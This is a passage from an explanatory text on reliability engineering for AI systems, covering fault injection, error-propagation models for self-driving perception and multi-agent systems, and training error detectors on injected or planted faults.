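Researchers fit such a model by comparing the perception software's output with what was really there. Piazzoni and colleagues used Apollo, an open-source driving system, and nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings with labelled objects. They then compared cars that used cameras, lidar (a laser scanner) or both in three simulated city scenarios.

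A fitted model can capture the timing of errors, which a hand-written one easily gets wrong. Suppose a car checks for pedestrians ten times a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of checks. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten checks in a given second is one in ten billion. If the misses come in spells that last a full second, the car loses the pedestrian for that long about once every ten seconds. The miss rate is the same in both cases, but the car is more likely to hit someone in the second. Piazzoni and colleagues likewise criticize standard accuracy scores for ignoring how long an error lasts and whether the missed object was in the car's way.

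Fitted models are tied to particular sensors, as Nascimento and colleagues object, so a new camera probably needs a new model. A fitted model is also limited to what the recordings contain, so a dataset without snow gives no information about errors in snow. Hand-written errors are the only option for conditions nobody has recorded. Privacy is an obstacle too, because five of the nine earlier sensor-error models that Piazzoni and colleagues list used private data, which made direct comparison impossible.

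The retailer could build a fitted model of its lookup tool by running the tool on old orders for which the right customer is already known. If the tool returns the older of two accounts in 70% of its mistakes, 70% of the injected mistakes should do so too. A hand-written model would probably pick another customer with the same name at random.

### Faults that tools didn't inject

Most experimenters inject whatever faults their software offers. In *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories to compare those faults with the failures engineers had seen in practice. They divided AI systems into six layers, from top to bottom: the user-facing service, model, framework, toolkit, platform and computing infrastructure.

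Yu and colleagues found a large gap between the causes of real failures and the faults that tools can inject. In the service layer, for example, real causes include outdated models, wrong file paths and too little computing power. The tools for that layer could inject bad data, faulty service calls, network trouble and attacks, none of which covers these deployment mistakes. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to tool builders paying too little attention to studies of real failures.

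At the start of 2026, there were almost no fault-injection tests for language-model agents to compare. *ReliabilityBench*, a test of tool-using agents published that January, lists six earlier agent benchmarks, of which one had partial fault injection and five had none. Several more injection tools for agents appeared over the next ten months.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) makes the most direct attempt to close the gap. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. The researchers searched 1,774 public code repositories of MCP software for reported incidents and set the mix of injected faults to match what they found. Their injector can make a fault permanent, transient or intermittent. Because public reports are incomplete, they describe their fault profile as a stress test, not a basis for certifying an agent.

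The new agent tools also inject no faults into the lower layers, only into replies and messages. Yet Yu and colleagues cite more than 100 failures during the training of a single Meta model, OPT-175B. Judging whether any injected fault resembles the real one closely enough requires field data.

### Obvious errors and plausible ones

In several of these experiments, agents handled obvious errors much better than plausible ones. In *AgentCheck* (2026), researchers altered the replies from an agent's tools in twelve ways and ran each alteration ten times on five agent set-ups. The agents passed 184 of 200 runs in which a tool failed to work properly, but only 95 of 200 in which the tool worked but returned poor data, the same kind of fault as returning the wrong Maria Lopez.

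AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into the replies that an agent receives from its language model. It intercepts the web traffic between the two, so the agent's code doesn't need to change. The six basic faults are a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30% of its length, garbled text and the wrong format. Each can affect either the text of the reply or its instructions to a tool. Each can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls, or at random on 30% of calls. That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Eight compound faults and nine tests that vary where in a task the fault occurs bring the total to 65.

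Tan and colleagues tried these on five agent systems, four language models and seven benchmarks. The table gives the average drop, in percentage points, in the share of problems each system solved at the first attempt on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

| Agent system | How it works | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Agents work in a fixed sequence | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
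| MAD | Agents debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Agents converse | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Agents revise their division of work | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder does worst with all four models, by a wide margin, probably because a damaged reply early in the sequence goes straight to the next agent. The ranking of the other three systems changes with the model. EvoMAC loses the least of any system with Claude, but more than MAD or AutoGen with each of the other models. These results only partly support the project's website, which says the ranking is identical for all four models and concludes that design, not the model, determines robustness.

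The fifth system, a single agent with tools, lost only 0.87 points on a different benchmark of software repairs. This small drop isn't necessarily a sign of robustness, because a system can't lose more points than it started with.

Shortened replies caused the largest drops in performance. They were also the hardest faults to diagnose afterwards, with a success rate of 4.3%, and developers tended to blame the model for them. Server errors and timeouts did less harm because the systems detected them and retried. Repeating a fault on every call cut performance by up to 62 points and removed most of the advantage of the sturdier designs.

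These averages weight all the fault configurations equally, but in practice some are more common than others. A company whose model provider mostly returns brief server errors should expect a much smaller fall than one that often receives truncated replies.

IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* code repository describes a check that many experiments lack. After each task, the software checks the log to see whether the fault took effect, and excludes the task if it didn't. This is the right approach, but it favors tasks with more calls. With a 30% chance of a fault on each call, a task with one call has a 30% chance of staying in the results, and a task with ten calls has a 97% chance. The remaining tasks are therefore longer, and probably harder, than the full set. An analyst should compare them with reference runs of the same tasks, because otherwise some of the measured drop in performance would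 come from excluding easier tasks.

### Errors that an agent has no way to catch

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each stage uses the previous stage's answer. It injected five kinds of error through the prompts, with 30 runs of each, and checked whether the final answer was right. It then presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through four members of staff.

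| Injected error | Right final answer, plain arithmetic | Right final answer, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The earlier context contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Two sub-agents give conflicting results | 0% | 0% |
| A stage acts too early | 0% | 0% |

Retrying didn't help in the bottom three rows, because the error was still there on the second attempt. Two other Claude models showed a similar pattern. The only difference in those rows was that Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting results in 10% of runs.

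The perfect score for tool failures is partly due to the task, because the model did the sum itself when the calculator failed. A refund agent can't work out a customer's bank account number itself if its lookup tool fails.

Zero recoveries in 30 independent runs are still consistent with a true recovery rate of up to about 10%. More importantly, the agent may have had nothing to check the false value against. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a step in which the model could correct errors. The model recovered in 67% of runs when they gave it the trusted value from the previous stage, and in 8% when they didn't, about the same as with no correction step. The zeros therefore mostly reflect what information the model had.

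The retailer faces the same problem when it writes its fake customer record, which should contain exactly the clues that a real mistake would. A real record would include an email address that the agent could compare with the one on the order. If the fake record has no email address, the test may be impossible to pass, and if the address is obviously invented, the test is too easy.

Chen and colleagues also counted how many later stages an error corrupted. The average rose from 0.9 in a three-stage chain to 4.7 in a seven-stage chain. They attribute this partly to the design, which requires each stage to use the previous answer. The experiments used one model working through prompts, not several connected agents. The whole project cost about $4, so this is a cheap way to find out which errors are worth testing more realistically.

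An experimenter can also accidentally reveal that a fault was injected. The injector for MCP faults adds a header to each altered reply so that nobody mistakes it for a real one, which is sensible as long as the header never reaches the model. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) addresses a similar problem with software that diagnoses faults from logs. It removed every sign of the injection from its 275 logs before asking for a diagnosis, and kept the correct answers in a separate file.

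### Three ways to see failures sooner

Error injection is a form of **accelerated testing**, in which engineers make a product fail faster than it would in normal use. For example, electronics makers run parts at high temperatures and use a formula relating temperature to ageing to estimate how long the parts would last at room temperature. Software doesn't wear out, but Hong and colleagues describe three kinds of acceleration that suit AI systems.

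The simplest way to see failures sooner is to use the system more. A car driven 200 miles a day will show its failures sooner than one driven 20. The number of miles between failures stays the same, so the results need no conversion, as long as the extra use doesn't cause failures of its own. If a thousand copies of the refund agent overload the payment system, the test will produce timeouts that would never occur in ordinary use.

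Engineers can also test with harsher inputs. Hong and colleagues suggest testing face recognition on identical twins. The equivalent for the refund agent is a list of customers who share names. Other harsher inputs include noisy data, adversarial attacks and injected errors.

Harsher environments are conditions the system was not trained for, which for a car could mean heavy fog. For an agent, Pan and colleagues suggest a tool that changes its reply format.

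Harsher inputs and environments raise the failure rate per request, but no known formula converts that rate to the rate in ordinary use, as one does for heat.

Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, applied harsher inputs to an image classifier in measured doses. According to Zheng and colleagues, who republished the data, the researchers trained the classifier on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70%. They used another 10,000 photographs to create attacks. One of their two methods changes an image x to

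x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L),

where L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ∇L says how L responds to each pixel. The formula moves every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction makes the answer worse. The other method takes several smaller steps. Faddi and colleagues drew ε at random between 0 and 1, counted the misclassified images, retrained the classifier on a mixture of clean and altered images, and repeated the process over many rounds, 30 in one example.

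Accuracy fell at first under the attacks, then recovered and improved with retraining. Models of the failure count fitted better when they included factors such as the noise level and the mix of attacks. These models relate the number of failures to the amount of stress, which is what a reliability engineer wants from an accelerated test.

The upper half of the stress range is less useful. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does in this kind of work, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any photograph plain grey. A classifier that fails at that level may have had nothing left to recognise. The dataset records the noise range for each run, so an analyst can concentrate on the low levels, where a person could still name the object.

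Retraining also means each round tests a slightly different classifier. The falling failure count shows that retraining worked against these attacks. To estimate the final version's failure probability, Faddi and colleagues would have to stop retraining and test that version on new images.

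## Modelling how errors spread through a system

In March the retailer's lookup tool made 40 errors and its payment step made 12. Bad lookups probably caused some of those 12, and the rest would have happened anyway. The retailer needs to know how many of the 12 came from bad lookups before it pays for a better lookup tool, because a better tool can prevent only those payment errors.

**Error propagation** is the process by which an error in one component raises the chance of errors in later components. Injection experiments suit the study of it, because the experimenter controls when the upstream errors happen and can record the time of every error that follows. Fenglian Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, did this with a simulated self-driving car. (Rong Pan, who co-wrote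 *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, is a different researcher.)

### Two detectors and a localisation stage

The simulation covers part of the car's perception system. A 2-D detector looks for vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and a 3-D detector looks for them in lidar scans. A localisation stage combines both detectors' results to locate each object on the road. If one detector misses a pedestrian, the other may still find them.

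The components exchange messages through the Robot Operating System, open-source software in which each component publishes its output for others to read. The injector intercepts a message, damages it and passes it on. For example, it might delete some of the lidar points or add noise to an image. The user chooses the component, the times and a probability p. At each chosen time, the injector damages the message with probability p.

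The simulation logs the time of every missed detection and localisation error, but not its cause. The localisation stage may lose a car because the detectors missed it, or even though both detectors found it. An error triggered by bad input is a **propagated error**. An error that a component makes regardless of its input is its **own error**, which Pan and colleagues call a primary error.

### An error rate that jumps and fades

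In the model, a component's intensity is its own constant rate plus a contribution from each earlier upstream error:

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβ exp(−β(t − tⱼ)).

Here λ₀ is the component's own rate, tⱼ is the time of the jth upstream error, and the sum covers every upstream error before time t. Each upstream component has its own α and β. When an upstream error occurs, the intensity jumps by αβ, and the increase fades at the rate β. The increase adds up to α over time, so α is the expected number of downstream errors that one upstream error triggers. The average delay before they occur is 1/β.

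The 2026 paper gives two versions of this formula. The general version leaves out the factor β, so one upstream error would trigger α/β downstream errors. The numerical example and the formulas for estimating the model both include β, as above, so this is the version to use.

In the numerical example, the downstream component's own rate is 0.5 errors per unit of time. Two upstream components make 0.2 errors each, and both α and β are 0.3. The downstream component's average error rate is therefore

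0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62,

and 0.12 of that, or 19%, comes from upstream. (The other version of the formula would give 0.9 and 44%.) An engineer could use this to decide what to repair. Perfect upstream components would remove only 19% of the downstream errors, while halving the downstream component's own rate would remove 40%.

Pan and colleagues assume that the effect fades because a car keeps receiving new data, which corrects or overrides old mistakes. They also assume that errors reach a component only from the stage directly before it, so effects multiply along a chain. If a third stage also had an α of 0.3, one error in the first stage would trigger 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 errors in the third.

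The assumption that a component makes its own errors at a constant rate is harder to accept. Pan and colleagues justify it by citing car-safety standards that call for consistent performance. But a component can still make more mistakes at dusk despite such a standard, and if both stages do worse at dusk, the model will count some of the extra downstream errors as propagated. The same problem arises with the refund agent when a network fault disrupts the lookup tool and the payment system at once. Injection largely avoids this problem because the experimenter can damage the upstream messages without changing anything else.

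### Estimating which errors came from upstream

The data don't show whether each downstream error arose on its own or propagated from a particular upstream error. If they did, estimating the model would be simple arithmetic. Pan and colleagues therefore use **expectation–maximisation** (EM), a standard method for estimating a model when some data are missing. EM starts with a guess at the rates, uses it to estimate the source of each error, uses those estimates to improve the rates, and repeats.

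EM estimates a label by dividing the intensity at the time of the error into its parts. Suppose upstream errors occurred at times 5 and 9, and a downstream error followed at time 10. The calculation below uses the values from the numerical example.

| Possible source | Contribution to the intensity at time 10 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The component itself | 0.500 | 85% |
| Upstream error at time 9 | 0.09 × e^(−0.3) = 0.067 | 11% |
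| Upstream error at time 5 | 0.09 × e^(−1.5) = 0.020 | 3% |

The method then treats these probabilities as fractions of an error. Suppose the probabilities for the retailer's 12 payment errors add up to 7 own errors and 5 propagated ones. The new estimate of the payment step's own rate is 7 a month, and the new α is 5/40, or 0.125 payment errors per bad lookup. The average delay of the propagated errors, weighted by their probabilities, gives the new β. A small correction allows for lookup errors at the end of March, whose effects may not appear until April. The new values change the label probabilities slightly, so the retailer repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

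Each repetition either raises the likelihood of the record or leaves it unchanged. For a component with errors at times tᵢ over a period of length T, the logarithm of that likelihood is

Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt.

The first term is large when the intensity was high at the times errors occurred. The second term keeps the estimated intensity from being high all the time, which would also make the first term large.

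The result is more useful for estimating what share of errors came from upstream than for explaining individual errors. The error at time 10 came soon after an upstream error, but there is still an 85% chance that it was the component's own. A retailer could use this method to learn that five of its 12 wrong payments probably began with a bad lookup, but not which five. To find the cause of a particular wrong payment, someone would have to read the agent's log.

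### Splitting the record into windows

EM compares each downstream error with every earlier upstream error. The numerical example has about 2,000 upstream errors and 3,100 downstream errors over 5,000 units of time, so each repetition checks about 3.1 million pairs. A record twice as long has four times as many pairs.

Pan and colleagues reduce the work by cutting the record into windows of equal length and considering only pairs within the same window. With 100 windows, about 31,000 pairs remain. Most of the discarded pairs were irrelevant because an upstream error has almost no effect after 50 units of time.

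However, some effects cross from one window into the next. If an upstream error occurs just before a boundary and triggers a downstream error just after it, the method cannot link the two and counts the downstream error as the component's own. Shorter windows create more boundaries, so the estimate of the own rate rises and the estimate of α falls. The table shows the average estimates from 100 simulated records, each 5,000 units long. The second and last columns are calculated from the true values and the estimates.

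| Window length | Effects that cross a boundary | Own rate (true value 0.5) | α (true value 0.3) | Share of errors propagated (true value 19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (no split) | 0% | 0.481 | 0.29 | 20% |
| 500 | 1% | 0.480 | 0.30 | 20% |
| 50 | 7% | 0.494 | 0.28 | 17% |
| 20 | 17% | 0.512 | 0.26 | 14% |
| 10 | 32% | 0.533 | 0.25 | 11% |

With the shortest windows, an engineer would conclude that upstream components cause 11% of the errors, when the true figure is 19%. Pan and colleagues prove that if the window length stays fixed, the estimates settle on values that are generally wrong, however long the record, so the windows have to get longer as the record does.

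Even without a split, the estimated own rate is 0.481, and with 100 records the gap from 0.5 is far too large to be chance. The program that generated the records seems to have produced about 3% too few errors. EM always matches the total number of errors in the record, and in every row the estimated own and propagated errors add up to about 0.60 per unit of time, not 0.62. This shortfall also makes windows of 50 look more accurate than they are, because the errors they wrongly count as the component's own partly offset it.

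Pan and colleagues choose a window length using the Friedman test, which ranks methods by their accuracy on the same datasets and checks whether the differences could be due to chance. They split the records into more and more windows until accuracy becomes significantly worse than without a split. For records of 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 units, the shortest acceptable window was always 50 units. The next shorter windows they tried, of 20 or 25 units, made accuracy significantly worse.

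An analyst with a real log can't repeat this test, because measuring accuracy requires the true values. But the example suggests a window of about 15 times the average delay, since the average delay was 1/0.3, or 3.3 units, and the window was 50. By this rule of thumb, if bad lookups lead to wrong payments after two minutes on average, half-hour windows should be long enough. It would be sensible to also try windows twice as long and see whether the estimates change.

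### Seven weather scenarios

Pan and colleagues then tested the model on the simulated car. They imitated bad weather by damaging the detectors' messages with the following probabilities.

| Weather | 2-D detector | 3-D detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Rain | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Fog | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In four scenarios the weather stayed the same for the whole run of 200 seconds. In the other three, the snow, rain or fog came and went, with injection only between 50 and 100 seconds and between 150 and 200 seconds. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times, fitted the models to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of errors in the last 20.

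They compared their model with three others, none of which uses information about upstream errors. One was a Poisson process with a constant rate. The other two, Musa–Okumoto and Gompertz, come from software testing, where the failure rate changes as programmers find and repair bugs.

The propagation model had the lowest average prediction error in all seven scenarios, but in steady weather the other models were about as accurate. It was clearly better only when the injection was intermittent.

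The tie in steady weather is expected, because when upstream errors arrive at a steady rate, so do the errors they trigger, and a constant rate describes the total well. In the numerical example, propagation makes the variance of the error count over a long period only about 6% larger than its mean, close to an ordinary Poisson process, where the two are equal.

### Why the other models did worse

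In the intermittent scenarios, errors are injected throughout the last 20 seconds but for only 80 of the first 180. Suppose the localisation stage makes 2 errors a second in clear weather and 6 a second in fog. A constant-rate model fitted to the first 180 seconds gives the average, about 3.8 a second, and predicts 76 errors for the last 20 seconds. The true number would be around 120. The model would be just as wrong if the fog had affected the localisation stage directly and no errors had propagated.

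The software-testing models can't reproduce this pattern either. The failure rate in the Musa–Okumoto model can only fall over time, which makes sense when programmers are removing bugs, but nobody repaired the car during these 200 seconds.

The comparison therefore shows that knowing when conditions are bad helps. The propagation model would have to beat a simpler model with the same information to show that it is the right way to use that knowledge. One candidate is a Poisson process with one rate for periods with injection and another for periods without. Another is a Poisson process whose rate depends on the number of upstream errors in the previous second. Either would take an afternoon to fit, and both might do about as well as the propagation model.

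Pan and colleagues also don't state whether the model received the detectors' errors from the last 20 seconds. It probably did, because otherwise it would have had to use the detectors' average error rate from the first 180 seconds, and its predictions would have been too low for the same reason as the constant-rate model's. If it did receive them, the result is still useful, since a car could use its detectors' current errors to judge how far to trust its localisation. But it is not a forecast of how many errors the localisation stage will make in the next 20 seconds, because that would require detector errors that haven't happened yet.

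A model can also predict the total correctly and still get the split between own and propagated errors wrong. Suppose the detectors make a steady 20 errors a second and the localisation stage makes 6. An own rate of 2 with an α of 0.2 gives 6, and so does an own rate of 4 with an α of 0.1. The detectors account for two thirds of the errors in the first case but only one third in the second. Intermittent injection helps to separate the two cases, because the localisation stage's own errors continue when the injection stops.

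### An earlier version with a clean run

An earlier version of the model separated a component's own errors from propagated ones more directly. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a simpler system with one camera and one object detector. They connected the driving simulator CARLA to the self-driving program Autoware. They first ran the system without injected faults to estimate the detector's own error rate. Then they kept that rate fixed, injected faults into the camera images and estimated only the propagation.

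The clean run removes most of the ambiguity if the detector's own error rate is the same in both runs. The 2026 method estimates everything from one record, which is necessary for field data because nobody can switch off the upstream errors. There is no reason to give up the clean run in a simulator, where the clear-weather scenario could serve as one.

The 2022 experiment used three kinds of image fault: distortion from raindrops on the lens, noise from a worn sensor, and damaged images. Damaged images led to the most missed objects and distorted ones to the fewest. Pan and colleagues fitted the model to nine units of time and predicted the tenth. They compared it only with a constant-rate Poisson process, which used no information about the images. The model's average prediction error was 15% lower for distorted images, 54% lower for noisy ones and 34% lower for damaged ones.

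*Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (2024) then extended the model to systems that combine several sensors, where a stage can have more than one component, such as the two detectors, and adapted EM to these stages. The main statistical addition in 2026 was the windows, which make long records manageable.

### Where the injection probabilities come from

Pan and colleagues based the injection probabilities on two published studies of detectors in bad weather. This is better than inventing them, but neither study measured the probability that a detector misses an object at a given moment.

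*Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for adding simulated rain, snow and fog to lidar scans. It reports average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. On recordings from Waymo cars, three detectors scored 16 to 22 points lower in real rain than in clear weather. In LISA's simulated rain, they scored 28 to 32 points lower. One older simulation method gave drops of 5 to 8 points, and another gave drops of about 50. The real rainy scenes were recorded on different streets from the clear ones, so part of the drop in real rain may have other causes.

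Pan and colleagues don't explain how they converted such scores into probabilities. The conversion matters because the detectors scored only 58 to 64 out of 100 even in clear weather, and one of them fell from 58 to 40 in real rain. An injector meant to add the effect of rain to a working detector should reflect the 18-point loss, not the full 60-point shortfall from a perfect score. It is also puzzling that the injection probability for snow is half that for rain, because in a separate test by Kilic and colleagues, two of three lidar detectors did about as badly in simulated snow as in simulated rain.

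For cameras, the source is *Vehicle Detection and Tracking in Adverse Weather Using a Deep Learning Framework* (2021), which tested a detector on DAWN, a collection of real photographs of bad weather. Kenk and Hassaballah explain in *DAWN* (2020) that they found the 1,000 images by searching Google and Bing for terms such as "heavy snow hits" and "nasty winter weather". People tend to post pictures of impressive snow, so detectors probably miss more in these images than on an average snowy drive. About 82% of the labelled objects are cars and 6% are people, so an overall score is a poor measure of how well a detector finds pedestrians.

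Still photographs also don't show how long an error lasts. The injector makes a separate random draw each time, so it rarely produces the long runs of missed detections that do the most harm. An α estimated from its scattered errors could therefore be too low for real fog.

### Errors that don't fade

Exponential decay is a poor description of how a wrong account number in the refund agent's working memory spreads. The number stays there until the case ends or something corrects it, whereas a car's old camera image stops mattering when a new one arrives.

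When several agents interact, an error can become more firmly established over time. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how language-model agents that reuse one another's messages can settle on a single false claim. This false consensus is stable once enough agents have repeated the claim. The paper uses the probability that each agent adopts the claim in each round of discussion, instead of an intensity that fades over time.

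In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid hidden labels by giving a group of agents the same question twice, with and without an injected error. Another language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1, and the researchers use these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes errors on. For example, if an injected error changes the first agent's input by 0.6 and the agent passes on half of that, its output changes by 0.3. If the next agent passes on 80%, the final answer changes by 0.24. The full model does this for four types of error at once, including factual errors and irrelevance, and allows one type to turn into another.

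Yu, Lu and colleagues tested the model on six ways of organising agents, including a fixed sequence, voting and debate, with three language models. The predicted and measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The model is therefore good at ranking arrangements by vulnerability, though a rank correlation doesn't show whether the predicted sizes of the effects are right. The researchers note that their scores measure the response to injected errors and are not probabilities of failing the task. They also used the model to choose which agent should receive extra documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points while increasing the text processed by 16%, but the comparison is with no extra documents, so some of the gain would probably have come from giving them to any agent.

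Paired runs would also be a good check on the car model. Pan and colleagues could replay the same 200 seconds without the injected faults. The localisation errors that disappeared would be the propagated ones, which they could compare with the labels EM estimated. The replay would have to use a fixed drive, because otherwise a missed pedestrian could change the car's braking, and the two runs would soon contain different traffic.

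### From the simulator to the road

Rong Pan and colleagues want engineers to use data to estimate how errors spread between AI agents, not just draw arrows on a diagram. The car model is a working example, but all the evidence for it comes from simulation. The test runs and fitting runs come from the same simulator, with the same injector and the same probabilities. Fenglian Pan and colleagues leave validation on field data to future work.

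The model also counts localisation errors rather than failures. If the car misjudges the position of a van parked across the street, probably nothing happens. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) makes the same point about perception errors in general, and adds that researchers had not sufficiently studied how such errors relate to collisions. To estimate a failure rate from localisation errors, an analyst would need the conditional failure probability for each kind of error, which depends on the traffic, the speed and how long the error lasts.

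Applying the model on the road would require knowing when the detectors made errors. The simulator can log these times because it has a record of what is actually on the street. A car in real traffic has no such record, so when its camera misses a cyclist, the error can be identified only if the lidar detected the cyclist or someone later labels the recording by hand.

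## Training error detectors on injected errors

People have to label failed agent runs by hand. Who&When, a public collection in which people marked the step that caused each failure, has only 184 runs. An injected error comes with its label because the experimenter already knows its location and type. Researchers therefore use injected errors to train models that detect, locate or repair mistakes.

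The retailer could use such a detector to check every refund and flag any that look wrong, or to find the step responsible in refunds that have already gone wrong. Checking every refund is much harder, because nearly all of them are fine.

### Planting bugs in working code

In software, the planted fault can be as small as one wrong variable name. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, trained a detector for Python code this way:

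1. Take a function from a popular package and assume that it works.
2. List the small changes that could break it: using the wrong variable, swapping two arguments, changing an operator such as < to >, or changing a simple value such as True to False. One short function in their paper allows 63 such changes.
3. Make one of the changes, and record its location and the change that would undo it.
4. Train the detector on both versions. It has to locate and repair the bug in the broken one and answer "no bug" for the original.

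A second model chooses which bugs to plant. It learns to pick the ones the detector gets wrong, and the two models train in parallel.

The best detector gave the right answer for 70.3% of a test set in which nine functions in ten had a randomly planted bug. On 2,374 real bugs from the history of Python packages, it located and repaired 26.4%. Most of the drop came from locating the bug, where accuracy fell from 81% to 34%. Given the correct location, the detector still chose the right repair for 72% of real bugs, down from 85%.

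Bugs chosen for difficulty can still be unrealistic. Wrong simple values made up 12% of the bugs that the second model planted but only 4% of real ones, while wrong comparisons made up 7% of planted bugs and 17% of real ones. Some planted "bugs" didn't change what the code did. For example, Python's text search returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns anything lower, so testing for "equal to −1" and "−1 or less" always gives the same result. A detector that trains on such examples learns to flag correct code.

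Allamanis and colleagues then ran the detector on popular packages and read 1,000 of its warnings. Only 19 were real bugs.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. In a test of 1,000 cases, half of them faulty, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones. Its **precision**, the share of alarms that are correct, is 95%. If only 1% of the cases are faulty, the same detector raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, and its precision is 15%. In general,

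precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of cases that are faulty, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

In real code, far fewer than 1% of programs have bugs. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) cites a ratio of about one buggy program to 2,000 correct ones, which would reduce this detector's precision to below 1%. The refund agent is an even harder case, because with 80 wrong payments in 80 million refunds, the detector would catch 72 wrong payments and raise 4 million false alarms.

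He and colleagues also separated the effect of bugs being rare from the effect of planted bugs differing from real ones. They trained a detector on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a planted wrong variable, and it was almost perfect on a test set of the same kind. When they replaced the planted bugs in the test with real ones, precision fell by only 7%, but recall, the share of bugs found, fell by 56%. When they then added a large amount of correct code to match real conditions, precision dropped to 3%, meaning most of the detector's alarms were false.

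### Bugs planted by people

OpenAI tried to make planted bugs more subtle by paying programmers to write them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug they added as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule. The contractors then rated several critiques of the code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train a new critic, CriticGPT.

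Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on planted bugs and in 63% on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. These figures measure preferences, not detection rates. ChatGPT's own bugs were easier for people to spot, because they came from answers in which a reviewer had already noticed a problem. The model's lead may have been smaller on these bugs partly because the human critics did better.

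General-purpose language models can now find most small bugs without special training. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed 42 hardware designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones, so planted bugs were still easier to find. False alarms were a bigger problem, because the models rejected about 22% of the correct designs. If 1% of designs had a bug, only about 4% of the rejected designs would be faulty.

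### Breaking a successful agent run

The same idea works for AI agents if the experimenter starts from a run that succeeded. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) pick a step in such a run and have a language model specify an error to introduce there, such as making a function return the wrong value. They replace the original step with the faulty version, let the agents continue, and check the final result. If the task now fails, they keep the run and label the altered step as the cause; otherwise, they try another step.

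The retailer could take refunds that went right and rerun them with the wrong-record fault from its injection experiment. Any run that then pays the wrong person becomes a training example labeled "lookup".

The label can be wrong, because a rerun might fail by chance even though the altered step did no harm. In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduce this risk by using settings that make the agents' replies as repeatable as possible. They also inject more elaborate errors, using plans that name one or more agents and the mistakes each should make, out of 14 types that other researchers had found in real failures. A language model then either changes what the agent reads or replaces what it writes. Between 34% and 77% of the plans caused a failure, depending on the agent system.

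Kong and colleagues produced 9,533 failed runs with 24,843 errors. In a check of 100 runs, three experts agreed with the automatic labels almost as closely as they agreed with one another (0.81 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Zhang and colleagues produced about 2,500 labelled runs, some from natural failures.

They used these runs to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on Who&When, where the failures occurred naturally. Without being given the task's correct answer, the model found the step responsible for the failure in about 9 of the 184 runs before training and about 59 after. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model with no such training, found about 60. The training clearly worked, and the resulting detector is cheaper to run than Claude Sonnet 4 but no more accurate. On Zhang and colleagues' own test set, the trained model found the right step in 19% of coding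 runs, 58% of mathematics runs and 36% of general tasks. That set mixes injected and natural failures, so these figures don't give a separate accuracy for each.

Kong and colleagues' results allow a clearer comparison. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B.

| Training | Faulty agents, injected failures | Faulty agents, natural failures | Agent and mistake, injected | Agent and mistake, natural |
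|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 49.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Copying the correct labels | 76.5 | 51.1 | 16.6 | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (rewards for correct answers) | 49.7 | 54.4 | 6.8 | 2.5 |

Training on the correct labels raised the score for identifying faulty agents by 41 points on injected failures and by 1 point on natural ones. One possible reason is that the injected runs contain more errors. In three of the systems, each with four agents, the injection plans targeted an average of about three or more agents, while Who&When lists one responsible agent per failure. A model can therefore score well on the injected runs by labeling nearly every agent as faulty.

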